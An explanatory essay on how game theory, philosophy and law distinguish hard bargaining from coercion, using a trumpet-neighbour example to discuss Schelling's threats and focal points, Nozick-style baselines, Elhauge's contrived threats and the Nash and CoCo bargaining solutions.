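# Where bargaining ends and coercion begins: focal points, disagreement and conflict

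## What is the difference between a threat and a hard bargain?

Two parties bargain when both could gain from an agreement but they want different terms. One party coerces another, in the ordinary sense, when it gets its way by making refusal painful. The two are hard to tell apart because turning down a bargain can also hurt. Yet people who haggle over a steep price will refuse an extortionist on principle, sometimes when refusing harms them far more than paying would. Anyone who does both needs a line between the demands they will negotiate over and the demands they refuse as coercion. Much of the thinking about this line comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

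Suppose a man has two neighbours who each own a trumpet, and each tells him that for $50 a month they won't play at 3 a.m. One is a hobbyist who likes playing at that hour but would give it up for money. The other is a racketeer who doesn't enjoy it and would get up to play only so that someone would pay him to stop. Most people would call the hobbyist's proposal a bargain and the racketeer's extortion, even though the words and the price are identical.

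The pair adapts an example from the economist David Friedman's *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994). Friedman writes that he would refuse to pay a modest tribute (a payment made only to avert harm by the recipient) to a neighbour who threatened a nightly fanfare, even if his legal defences cost more than the tribute. But he might simply try to buy off a neighbour whose soap factory fouled the air.

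To distinguish the cases, suppose quiet nights are worth $100 a month to the sleeper. Playing is worth $40 a month to the hobbyist, while the racketeer loses sleep worth $10 a month by playing.

| Outcome | Sleeper | Hobbyist | Racketeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trumpet, no payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No trumpet, $50 paid | −50 | +50 | +50 |
| Trumpet, no payment | −100 | +40 | −10 |

Game theorists describe a bargaining problem by listing the payoffs the parties could reach together and the payoffs each gets without an agreement, called the disagreement point. With the hobbyist, the disagreement point is the bottom row, and any payment between $40 and $100 for silence would leave both men better off. An outcome is efficient if no other available outcome would help one party without hurting the other. Playing the trumpet is inefficient with either neighbour. Silence is efficient at any price,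 including zero, so efficiency doesn't determine who should pay for it.

The sleeper cannot distinguish the two neighbours by his own column either, because with each of them he can pay $50 or lose $100. They differ in what they would do if nobody could pay anybody. The hobbyist would play, and the racketeer would stay in bed. What would happen without payment is a baseline, the standard for judging whether a proposal makes its target better or worse off. The deal leaves the sleeper $50 better off than the hobbyist's baseline but $50 worse off than the racketeer's, under which he would have had quiet for free. Other baselines are possible, and philosophers dispute which of them defines coercion.

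The same puzzle appears in the history of the word "blackmail", which Russell Hardin, in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, traces to the payments in cattle or labour that English people near the Scottish border made to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. Hardin sees an ordinary exchange of services when the chieftain kept other marauders away, but something like racketeering when he sold protection from his own raids. Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman, in *Blackmail*, complain that legal writers lack a definition that meaningfully separates blackmail from the lawful threats of commerce. They note that everyone agrees a key employee may threaten to quit unless his wages rise. Doing so when his employer is especially vulnerable may be sharp practice, but it is not a crime.

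### Commitments, threats and warnings

Suppose the sleeper and the hobbyist both know all the figures. Both prefer any payment between $40 and $100 to no deal, but the figures don't determine which payment they will agree on. Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition), that "there is no resting place" in such a bargain, because each side would take less rather than lose the deal and knows this about the other. If the hobbyist holds out for $80, the sleeper can answer that the hobbyist would surely settle for $60, and the hobbyist can make much the same argument in reply.

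His solution is commitment, a binding and visible restriction on one's own later choices. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. Saying that he won't pay more achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he ever pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $16,500 would now cost him $21,500, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller may pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. And if the buyer and seller each commit by letter to incompatible prices before reading the other's letter, there is no sale.

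The size of a demand is a poor guide to whether it is extortion. The buyer in this story has taken most of what there was to gain, but this is only a hard bargain, because a seller who refuses still has his house and is no worse off than if the buyer had never called. A hobbyist who binds himself to accept nothing under $99 is also driving a hard bargain, since the sleeper who pays is still a dollar better off than with the trumpet. A racketeer who wants only $5 asks for far less, yet his victim ends up worse off than if the two had never met.

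Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings gets closer to the difference. In his terms, a speaker who threatens tries to change the target's behaviour by announcing a conditional harm that he would not carry out for its own sake. The racketeer, for example, would rather stay in bed once the sleeper has refused. A speaker who warns says what he would do anyway, in his own interest, if the other does not comply. Schelling suggests that an owner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is warning him, while an owner who says he will shoot is threatening him. By this test the hobbyist warns and the racketeer threatens, and their cases differ only in the sign of one number in the table's bottom row. Branislav Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, defines a threat differently, as a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes. Taken alone, that definition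 could cover the hobbyist too.

Someone giving a warning only has to convince the listener that it is true, while someone making a threat has to be believed even though he would prefer not to carry it out. He can stake his reputation on it, or hand the job to an agent whose pay depends on doing it. He can also bluff that he would mind carrying it out little or not at all, which for the racketeer means pretending to play the trumpet as a hobby. This makes it hard for the sleeper to tell his two neighbours apart, because the difference between them is a private taste for the trumpet, which the racketeer has every reason to fake.

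Schelling rejects the idea, which he found in the work of the game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that the racketeer must suffer less than his victim for his threat to work. If playing cost the racketeer $500, a sleeper who was certain he would play anyway would still pay the $50.

Extortion also needs a promise, because nobody pays a man who will play regardless. Schelling had some trouble defining promises, and the definition he preferred was a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as he chooses. The hobbyist's warning is easy to believe if he really enjoys playing, but his promise to stop is not, because he would still enjoy playing after he was paid. The racketeer's threat is hard to believe, but his promise to stay in bed is quite plausible, at least until he wants more money. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a forum post, points out that a speaker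 has to keep a promise that works but never has to carry out a threat that works, so a racketeer whom everybody pays never has to play.

The distinction between threats and warnings concerns the speaker's incentives, not whether the demand is right or wrong. Schelling's examples of threats include calling a costly strike over a few cents of pay, which most people would regard as rough bargaining at worst. A party may reasonably want to draw the line between hard bargaining and coercion somewhere else.

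### Focal points

If payoffs leave the outcome open, something outside the payoffs may settle it. Schelling proposed the focal point, also called a Schelling point, which is an outcome or rule that parties converge on because each expects the other to find it conspicuous. He asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City, with no place arranged and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he asked them to guess the time as well, nearly all said noon. The respondents came from around New Haven, Connecticut, which Schelling says may have shaped their answer. This is consistent with his theory, since what is conspicuous depends on who the people are and what they know about each other.

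Focal points also helped players coordinate when their interests conflicted. In one game, two players each chose heads or tails without talking. If both chose heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both chose tails, A got $2 and B got $3. If their choices differed, neither got anything. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. Most B's chose heads even though it offered them the smaller prize, because they expected A to expect it. In another game, two players each wrote down a claim to a share of $100, and neither got anything if the claims added up to more than $100. Thirty-six of 40 people claimed $50.

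Small details could move the focal point. Schelling told pairs that they had incomes of $100 and $150 and had to share a $25 tax without communicating. Most proposed $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, the most common answer went back to an even split. The sample was small, and Schelling himself called it unscientific.

Unlike these players, neighbours can speak to each other, but Schelling claimed that focal points matter even when people can talk. Two parties can settle only at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat, and a conspicuous point gives them a reason to stop there. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm, but if he comes down to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

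Friedman explains why talk alone does not settle a bargain. When two people divide a dollar, each gains by declaring that he will accept nothing under ninety cents, whether or not this is true, so the other can ignore it. However long they talk, neither can convincingly tell the other the least he would accept. A man who insists on half is easier to believe, because if he gives up the obvious division, he doesn't know where he will end up.

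The evidence here is thinner than for the silent games. Schelling argues by analogy from those games and adds examples of real negotiations that ended on round numbers, precedents or equal shares. In one, contributions to UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, were set at a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. He admits that the United States also preferred this formula, so American power could explain the result just as well. He also concedes that focal points probably have less force when people can talk. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues more broadly that his bargaining theory is constrained by microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War, and that it misrepresents the Cuban and Vietnamese cases he used to illustrate it.

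### Why both sides must see the same line

The sleeper would like to pay hobbyists and refuse racketeers. Refusing protects him only if the racketeer knows beforehand that he will refuse. Friedman observes that there is no point in making a demand of someone who is known never to back down. But if the racketeer learns this only after committing himself to play unless he is paid, he will play anyway. Schelling likewise says that the time to show obstinacy is before the other side commits itself.

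The racketeer must also be able to work out that the refusal applies to him. Schelling advises tying threats to visible acts rather than intentions, accepting some arbitrariness, and leaving little room for judgment, and the same advice applies to refusals. If the limit is vague, both sides will be tempted to agree afterwards that nobody crossed it. Schelling cites the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid to Europe, which declared in 1950 that it would give larger allotments to countries with especially sound policies and smaller ones to the others. But it had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked later whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan was hard to take seriously.

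The sleeper's rule "I refuse extortion" has the same defect, because it depends on motives he cannot observe. A much cruder rule is "I pay only neighbours who had already been playing for a year before we first spoke." It excludes an honest hobbyist who moved in last month, but every neighbour can tell whether it applies to them.

Roger Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that deterring an adversary paradoxically requires coordinating with him, since he must understand the policy in detail. Myerson is writing about national borders, where a country may react strongly to a tiny incursion for fear that others will otherwise expect it to surrender much more. This keeps the peace as long as both neighbours put the border in the same place. If they don't, one country's defence looks like a provocation to the other, which hits back harder. The honest hobbyist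 who moved in last month is in a similar position when the sleeper mistakes him for a racketeer and slams the door. He was only naming his price, and he will go on playing because he likes it, perhaps louder than before.

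## Can threats be told from offers without a shared convention?

The sleeper turned away an honest hobbyist because he could not see his neighbour's motives. Even if he had known each neighbour's motives, and exactly how much each liked playing, he would still have needed a test to decide from those facts who was making a threat and who was making an offer. If a test worked from the facts alone, two strangers with no shared customs could each apply it and reach the same answer. Philosophers, lawyers and game theorists have proposed several. Most of these tests classify the racketeer's proposal as a threat, but they give different answers about the hobbyist's, and each has trouble with some case in which most people feel fairly sure of the answer.

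### Nozick's two kinds of expectation

Much of the modern debate starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). In his account, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of the target's action worse than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. A highwayman who demands your money or your life is threatening you, because travellers normally keep both. Most later philosophical work on coercion has kept this method of comparing the target's situation with a baseline, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*.

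Nozick used "expected" to mean both what we predict people will do and what morality requires them to do. These usually agree, but not in his best-known example. A slave-owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, and the slave would be glad to take it. But it is a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner has no right to beat or own him. Nozick thought the moral baseline was the right one in this case.

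But Nozick did not always use the moral baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of his cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict his dose for $20 now also wants him to do a disagreeable job. Morality presumably requires the dealer to sell him nothing, so by that standard the proposal is an offer. Nozick called it a threat, because the addict had been counting on his dose at the usual price. His rule was to use whichever baseline the target prefers.

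The predicted baseline can wrongly count a price rise as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick's essay of the same name, gives the example of a customer who has paid ten lira for bread for a year until the shop raises the price. He is now worse off than in the normal course of events, so the shopkeeper seems to have threatened him. Harry Frankfurt made the same objection, and Zimmerman agrees that a buyer who can get a better price elsewhere has received only an unattractive proposal.

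The normal course of events is sometimes unclear. Suppose a man is drowning and a passer-by will pull him out only for a fee. The passer-by is making a threat if people in that place usually rescue strangers, but an offer if they usually let strangers drown. A passer-by and a drowning man from different countries could therefore apply Nozick's test correctly to the same words and get different answers. The trumpet case is also unclear. The hobbyist normally plays, so by the predicted baseline he is making an offer. But if he is morally obliged to let people sleep at 3 a.m., the sleeper will prefer the moral baseline, which makes the hobbyist's proposal a threat.

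### Baselines with and without rights

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) sets the baseline mainly by rights. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target with less than he has a right to. This resolves the slave case without any rule about preferences, and it resolves the bread case because nobody has a right to last year's price. It also explains a case from the philosopher Daniel Lyons, in which a man has given up hope of being repaid and his debtor proposes to pay him if he first does a disagreeable job. The man may welcome the proposal, but it is a threat because he has a right to the money whether or not he does the job.

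The trumpet case is harder. If the sleeper has a right to quiet, then both neighbours are threatening him. If he has no such right, then neither is, and even the racketeer is only making an offer. The neighbours differ in their motives, but a right to quiet doesn't usually depend on why someone is making noise. We could add a right not to suffer harm that someone inflicts purely for leverage, but then we would need a way to recognise such harm, which was the original problem. In another of Lyons's cases, a donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. The college has no right to his money and his cause may be just, but Zimmerman still considers this a coercive threat.

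The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out that Wertheimer accepted several baselines and thought the choice among them depends on what is at issue. This flexibility makes his view easier to defend but less useful to two parties who disagree about what is at issue.

Zimmerman had objected to moral baselines in general six years earlier. He asked whether employers coerce workers who must choose between a bad job and starvation. Socialists and defenders of the free market have long argued about this, and both assume that coercion would count against capitalism because it takes away freedom. But if an employer coerces only when he violates someone's rights, the two sides must first decide whether capitalism violates rights, and after that nobody would care whether it is coercive. Zimmerman wanted a definition that explained why coercion is wrong, and he found the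 explanation in the victim's frustrated wish not to face the choice.

Zimmerman used only a morally neutral baseline and conceded that the slave-owner is making an offer, but he called it a coercive one. In his view, an offer is coercive if the target would strongly prefer some other feasible starting position and the person making the offer is actively keeping the target out of it. The slave would rather be free, and the owner stops him from leaving. Freeing the slave would cost the owner a lot, but Zimmerman doesn't think that makes freedom unfeasible, because a high cost can excuse someone who merely fails to help but not someone who actively prevents the target from reaching the better position.

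He illustrates the third condition with two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and the next day offers him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. The second had nothing to do with the kidnapping but gets to the beach earlier and makes the same offer. Both exploit the man, but only the first coerces him, because only he put the man there. Frankfurt and Lyons, by contrast, thought that taking enough advantage of someone's need could be coercion in itself.

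An editor at the journal sent Zimmerman an awkward pair of cases. In the first, a thief steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living and offers to return it if the owner does an unpleasant job. In the second, the driver who needs the car had stolen it years before, and the true owner takes it back and makes him the same offer. Zimmerman's conditions seem to apply equally to both cases, and the only obvious difference is who owned the car. He admitted that he wasn't sure about the second case, and suggested that if his theory explained enough, we might have to give up a few intuitions.

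The hobbyist is also a problem for him. Only the hobbyist's trumpet keeps the sleeper from having a quiet night, so the hobbyist is actively preventing the situation that the sleeper would prefer. That would make the hobbyist's proposal a coercive offer. Some people may accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Gorr (1986), describes an account in which a man who asks for a fee to change his television-watching coerces a neighbour who disapproves of it.

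Zimmerman suspected that at least some cases need a further condition about intentions. He compared a prosecutor who brings a serious charge because he can prove it, and only later thinks of offering a plea bargain, with one who brings the same charge on weak evidence to frighten the defendant into a deal. Only the second seemed coercive to him. A condition about intentions would also clear the hobbyist of coercion, since he doesn't play in order to be paid, but the verdict would then depend on a motive his neighbour can't see.

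These difficulties have made some philosophers doubt the whole approach. Scott Anderson argues that it has had trouble explaining why coercion has seemed so important in social and political life (*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*).

### Harm to both sides

Game theorists have a simpler test. Someone makes a threat when he says he will respond to the target's choice with an act that leaves them both worse off than if he did not do it. This is close to Schelling's definition, and it separates the two trumpeters in the same way. It also works for a company that tells a supplier to cut its prices by 5 per cent or lose the order. This is a warning, and perhaps even a favour, if the company has found a cheaper supplier, but it is a threat if the company has no other supplier and is bluffing.

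The test goes wrong in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and the second player announces, "I will reject any offer below half." Rejecting an offer of $4 would cost him $4 and the first player $6. Since this harms both, the test counts his announcement as a threat, just as it does the racketeer's, though most people would say he is standing up for a fair share. Refusing low offers only some of the time, a policy discussed later, would also be a threat. So would any condition under which someone might refuse a profitable trade.

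The test also fails to classify some robbers' demands as threats. Suppose a robber with a gun demands a man's wallet. If a shot would bring the police, the robber would rather leave than fire, so by this test his demand is a threat. But suppose the man has seen the robber's face, and the robber would be safer killing him if he resists. Shooting would then benefit the robber, so by this test he is only giving a warning.

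This odd result has some merit. The victim of the second robber is better off for hearing the demand, because the robber would simply have shot him if he were deaf. The test therefore measures whether being someone the speaker can talk to harms the target. We still call the second robbery coercion rather than a bargain because we compare the victim's position with an evening on which no robber turned up, while the test compares it with what this robber will do once he is there.

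The test could avoid classing a player who insists on half as making a threat by exempting refusals that leave the other side a fair share. Half is an obvious fair share when the players are in identical positions, but otherwise someone has to define a fair share before the test can be applied, which bargaining formulas are meant to do.

### Being known to refuse

Under a test that has circulated on decision-theory forums, a proposal is extortion if the target would do better by being known in advance to refuse it, and trade if he would do better by being known to accept it. If a sleeper is known never to pay for silence, the racketeer has no reason to play, but the hobbyist plays anyway and keeps him awake. The test therefore seems to draw exactly the distinction the sleeper wants. It may even classify the demand of a robber who gains by shooting as extortion, as long as he would have chosen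 a different victim had he known that this one would resist.

Unfortunately, it also counts an ordinary seller as an extortionist. Suppose a bicycle is worth $100 to its owner and $200 to a buyer, and the owner asks for $190. If the owner had known for certain that the buyer would refuse anything above $110, he would have sold it for $110. The buyer would have done better by being known to refuse $190, so the owner is an extortionist by this test. The same would be true if he asked for $150 or $120. A buyer who offers $110 is also an extortionist, because the owner would gain from being known to refuse that price. At almost any price, the test counts both of them as extortionists.

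Asking whether the target would do better by being known to refuse all deals with whoever is proposing one repairs the test for the bicycle sale, but seems to give the wrong answer in other cases. A buyer with that reputation gets no bicycle, so the sale counts as trade. But suppose two flatmates care equally about a clean flat, and one of them has always done all the cleaning. She announces that she will stop unless he does half. He would have done better by being known never to clean, because she would have gone on cleaning by herself rather than live in a mess. The repaired test therefore counts her demand as extortion, though I doubt many people would side with him.

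Two further cases show why we can't identify extortion from a table of payoffs alone. A child throws a tantrum in a shop until his father buys him a toy, and the father would do better if he were known never to give in. A woman will kick and scream if anyone grabs her purse, and a thief would do better if he were known to grab purses no matter how much their owners kicked. Both the child and the woman make trouble unless they get their way, but the child is something of an extortionist and the woman is not, because she already owned the purse and he didn't own the toy.

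### Extortion, trade and brinkmanship

Stuart Armstrong, writing on the same forums, argues that extortion and trade differ very little apart from what he calls the default point, the state of affairs that counts as the starting position. With the flatmates, her strike takes something away from him if the default is that she cleans, but if the default is that they share the work, she has only stopped doing him a favour.

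In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong contrasts two ways of pressing a demand. An extortionist says he will hurt you unless you give him something, even if doing so hurts him too. Someone who practises brinkmanship says he will wreck a deal you both want unless he gets better terms, even if he loses by it. The two demands are worded nearly the same way, but Armstrong thinks other people react to them very differently.

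A protection racket with twenty shops on its list may welcome one shopkeeper's refusal, because burning down his shop will keep the other nineteen in line. Being known for never giving in therefore doesn't protect him. A businessman with twenty possible partners, however, gains nothing by wrecking one deal to prove his toughness, because the others will then offer him fewer and worse deals. This makes him easier to refuse. Both outcomes depend on the number of people on each side.

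| Who can make demands | Who can receive them | Example | Extortion | Brinkmanship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | The two Cold War superpowers | No real difference from brinkmanship; no best policy | No real difference from extortion |
| One | Many | A protection racket, or a businessman with many possible partners | Effective and hard to resist | Ineffective |
| Many | One | A government facing many terrorist groups | The target gains by resisting | Even less effective |
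| Many | Many | Rival gangs and many shops | Several stable outcomes, hard to predict | Ineffective |

The superpowers case matters most here. Armstrong says they had no clear default state and neither could leave or ignore the contest, so he finds no real difference between extortion and brinkmanship there. In the other rows, he assumes that nobody can force anyone into a deal and that everybody has roughly the same idea of a fair one. If people have several ideas of fairness, he allows that brinkmanship can work as long as onlookers don't find it excessive. He expects some average of their views to emerge, but gives no evidence for this.

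A reader questioned the contrast by citing Walmart, a buyer so large that suppliers may have to accept its cut-rate prices, which looks like successful brinkmanship. Armstrong replied that it was closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible customer will go out of business if that customer refuses to buy. He imagined that no supplier would go below $10 and that investigating each one cost Walmart $1. If Walmart publicly turns down an offer of $10.50, it will have to spend at least $11 on a replacement, and it accepts that loss to build a reputation. The reader doubted that refusing an expensive supplier had to hurt Walmart. Armstrong's reply also makes the label depend on whether the supplier could survive without the deal, even though refusing to buy is legal and an ordinary part of bargaining.

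### Contrived threats

Courts face this problem when one party to a contract demands better terms, the other gives in, and one of them later sues. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Einer Elhauge (2016) proposes that a threat to do something otherwise lawful is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the speaker would not have done what he threatened if he had been unable to make any threat. If he would have done it anyway, he has given an uncontrived warning.

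His argument compares warnings and threats by what would happen if the speaker had to keep quiet. Suppose a supplier says he will stop deliveries unless his customer agrees to new terms. If this is a warning, deliveries would stop even if he kept quiet, and both of them would rather have the new terms, so banning the warning hurts them both. If it is a contrived threat, the original contract would continue if he kept quiet, which the customer prefers. Banning the threat doesn't block useful changes either. If the new terms are worth $100 to the supplier and cost the customer $60, the supplier can pay him an $80 bonus to agree. If they cost the customer $150, the supplier wouldn't pay enough to get his agreement, but the change would leave the two of them worse off overall. Customers who expected such threats would ask for better terms at the start and rely less on the contract, so allowing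 them would hurt suppliers too in the long run.

Elhauge's leading example is the American health-care law of 2010. Congress offered the states new money to expand Medicaid, a health programme for people on low incomes, and threatened to cut off their existing Medicaid money if they refused. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the threat to the existing money but let Congress withhold the new money. Elhauge points out that hardly anyone in Congress wanted to abolish Medicaid. If Congress could not have made the threat, it would have left the old programme running, so the threat was contrived. But it would not have offered the new money without requiring the expansion, so saying it would withhold that money was a warning. The Court's ruling therefore matches Elhauge's distinction between threats and warnings.

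A contrived threat can be credible. A loan shark gains nothing directly from cutting off one of a debtor's fingers, but it convinces the debtor that the loan shark will cut off the next. Elhauge uses cases like this to argue against scholars who would enforce any agreement that resulted from a credible threat.

Elhauge objects that the moral part of Nozick's baseline is vague, because Nozick never says what morality requires. He also argues that the moral part changes the verdict only when the speaker would have done the wrong thing anyway, and banning the proposal then just means that the wrong thing happens. By this reasoning, if a law stopped the slave-owner from making his proposal, the slave would be beaten, so the sensible remedy is to punish the beating. That seems right about what the law should forbid, but it doesn't answer Nozick's question of whether the slave is coerced. One can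 think that he is and still want him to have the choice. Elhauge also criticises baselines that depend on what the target expected before the threat. Nearly everyone with a contract expects the other side to keep it, so nearly every announced breach would be coercive, even by a supplier who was certain to stop anyway.

Elhauge's test does settle a case that Nozick found difficult. As the handout describes it, an employer truthfully tells his workers that he would close his factory if they voted for a union, but he says so to deter them. For Elhauge only the closure matters, and since the employer would have closed the factory after such a vote even without announcing it, this is a warning. The hobbyist is in the same position when he tells the sleeper that he will play.

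Elhauge disagrees with Schelling about timing. He reads Schelling as looking at the speaker's preferences just before he speaks, which leaves a loophole. Suppose the racketeer first bets a friend $30 that he will play in any month when nobody pays him. If the sleeper refuses to pay, playing costs the racketeer $10 and staying in bed costs him $30, so he now prefers to play and can honestly say so. On Elhauge's reading of Schelling, that is a warning. By Elhauge's own test it is still a contrived threat, because the racketeer would never have made the bet if he couldn't use it to demand money. This reading may be a little unfair to Schelling, who thought of such bets as ways to make threats believable. But any test that judges a threat only by the speaker's current preferences, as the mutual-harm test does, has this loophole.

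Elhauge's rule is weakest when the threat is about price. If Bill Gates arrives in an emergency room and the doctor won't treat him for less than $1 billion, her threat is contrived, because she would have treated him at her usual rate. In 1849 whalers from three ships found a fourth ship stranded on rocks in the Arctic and bought its whale oil for very little. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the sale. Salvage law set a default price at which the whalers would happily have taken the oil, so their threat to leave it behind was contrived. Elhauge admits that this result "depends critically on having some known, desirable price baseline". He adds that if the whalers had made a business of searching for stranded ships, it would matter whether the default price covered the cost of the search. If it didn't, they would not have been there, and a demand for more would be a warning.

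Often there is no such price. A worker may have skills that are worth more to her employer than to anyone else, and a tenant may value a shop's location more than any other tenant would. Elhauge concedes that his test does not help divide the extra value. Each side would have accepted a worse price if it had been unable to insist on a better one, so both are making contrived threats. The hobbyist's $50 raises the same difficulty, because he would have settled for $41 and the sleeper would have paid $99.

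### How much the facts can settle

Every one of these tests compares the proposal with a baseline that can't be read from the table of payoffs. The tests that depend most on this outside baseline are Wertheimer's, which can't be applied until the parties agree about rights, and Nozick's when prediction and morality give different baselines. Zimmerman replaces rights with the question of who is preventing what, but seems to need motives as well. The mutual-harm test needs only the speaker's payoffs once the target has refused, but as a result it classifies a fair-minded player as a threatener and a determined robber as an adviser. The known-refusal test requires someone to specify which deals the target is refusing, and even then it ignores what already belonged to whom. Armstrong acknowledges that the result depends mostly on the choice of default point.

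Elhauge's test goes furthest without a shared convention. Whether a person would have acted in a world without threats is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer. Two strangers who knew the racketeer's tastes could agree that he would not have acted, without having any convention in common. But they could not work out from the same kind of facts how much the hobbyist may charge before his bargaining becomes extortion. Courts set that limit with a market rate or a rule of salvage law, but people have to share such a standard before they can use it. Where there is neither, the parties need another way to choose a number between $40 and $100, and some game theorists have tried to calculate one from the payoffs.

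## Can a bargaining formula draw the line?

If a formula could turn payoffs into a single price, the sleeper and the hobbyist would know which price between $40 and $100 to settle on. The sleeper might also use it to work out what, if anything, he owes the racketeer. Either side could do the sum and get the same answer, and the neighbours would not have to decide which of the philosophers' baselines is right.

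### Nash's product rule

The best-known formula comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash. For each possible agreement, it multiplies the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, and the solution is the agreement with the largest product. If the parties get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, they should choose the payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

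If the sleeper pays the hobbyist $50 for silence, the sleeper gains $50 compared with a month of trumpet playing and the hobbyist gains $10, so the product is 500. At $70 they gain $30 each and the product is 900, the maximum. When both parties can pay in money and value it equally, the rule always gives them equal gains.

Multiplying the gains matters more when there is no money. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter nine objects, and under the rule Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, but the units are arbitrary, so we can't conclude that Bill did better. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double every product, so the same swap would still have the largest one. If we added the gains instead, changing the units could change which swap is chosen.

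Nash derived the rule from a few assumptions. The parties do not settle on an agreement if both would prefer another. If their positions are exactly symmetrical, they gain equally. If some agreements they would not have chosen become unavailable, they choose the same one as before. Only the product rule satisfies all of these whatever units the parties use to measure their gains. Models of haggling also give the rule some support. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of how agents who cannot communicate might compromise, describes one in which two parties take turns making offers and each rejection carries a small risk that talks collapse. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the deal they reach approaches the one Nash's rule selects.

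However, Nash's rule divides the gains over a disagreement point that we have to choose first. Nash limited his 1950 paper to cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which excludes the racketeer's threat to play the trumpet at 3 a.m. If we apply the rule to him anyway, the price is $45 if disagreement means that he plays and zero if it means that he doesn't.

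### When each side picks its threat

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations with threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. These two commitments determine the disagreement point, and the product rule then gives the bargain. Since both parties know this, each picks the threat that will get it the best bargain, even if it would hate to carry the threat out.

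In an example of Treutlein's, two players would get 3 each if they did not cooperate and each made his best reply to the other. From that starting point, the product rule would give them 4 each. But one player can also do something that cuts his own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. If he commits himself to doing it if talks fail, his share of the bargain rises to 4.75 and the victim's falls to 2.5, which is less than the 3 the victim would have got if negotiation had been impossible.

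Treutlein doubts that people can usually commit to such threats. He also thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse to give in to coercion, and so refuse to treat an opponent's threat as the disagreement point. That may be good advice, but agents can follow it only if they can already tell which disagreement points are coercive.

For two players who can pay each other in money that both value alike, the calculation becomes much simpler. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that several rival theories of bargaining with threats all give the same answer in this case, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. It has two ingredients. M is the largest total payoff that the players could produce together. V comes from an imaginary contest in which each player tries only to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. The contest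 is zero-sum, meaning that one player's lead is the other's deficit, so game theory gives it a definite value, which is the lead that player 1 can guarantee himself. The CoCo value is then:

- for player 1, M/2 + V/2
- for player 2, M/2 − V/2

Kalai and Kalai illustrate it with two hot-dog sellers who must each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they want 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. If both go to the same place, they split the customers. They earn the most in total, $240, when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. In the imaginary contest both go to the beach, where the first earns $50 and the second $100, so V is −50. The first seller should therefore get $95 and the second $145. The first earns only $40 at the airport, so the second pays him $55 for going there.

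This seems a sensible bargain, and nobody has made a threat. Without a deal, each seller would earn more at the beach whatever the other did, so both would go there anyway.

Suppose that player 1 can either do nothing, which leaves both players with 0, or strike player 2, which leaves player 1 with −1 and player 2 with −4. Player 2 has no move. The best total is 0, when nobody strikes. In the imaginary contest, player 1 strikes because that puts him 3 ahead of player 2, so V is 3. The CoCo value is therefore 1.5 for player 1 and −1.5 for player 2, which means player 2 should pay a tribute of 1.5 to avert a strike that player 1 would never want to make. We get the same figure if we take the strike as the disagreement point. Calling it off saves the two players 5 in total, and splitting that equally moves them from −1 and −4 to 1.5 and −1.5.

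### The cost of rewarding threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (2022), the forum writer Diffractor points out that people who adopted the CoCo value would have a reason to invent ever nastier ways of hurting each other, even though they would not need to use them. A player who acquires a costless way of doing something his opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid should be able to demand $500 for not doing it.

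Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only one that satisfies six conditions, so getting rid of these tributes means giving up at least one. Diffractor rejects the condition that a player can never lose by having more options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve, but if it has one, the opponent can start demanding that its driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, player 2 might pay to stop a machine that can only strike him, but this doesn't mean he should pay a man who can choose not to. A commenter on the post was less sure, because a driver with a wheel can still adopt a policy of going straight, and perhaps he should if it gets him better results.

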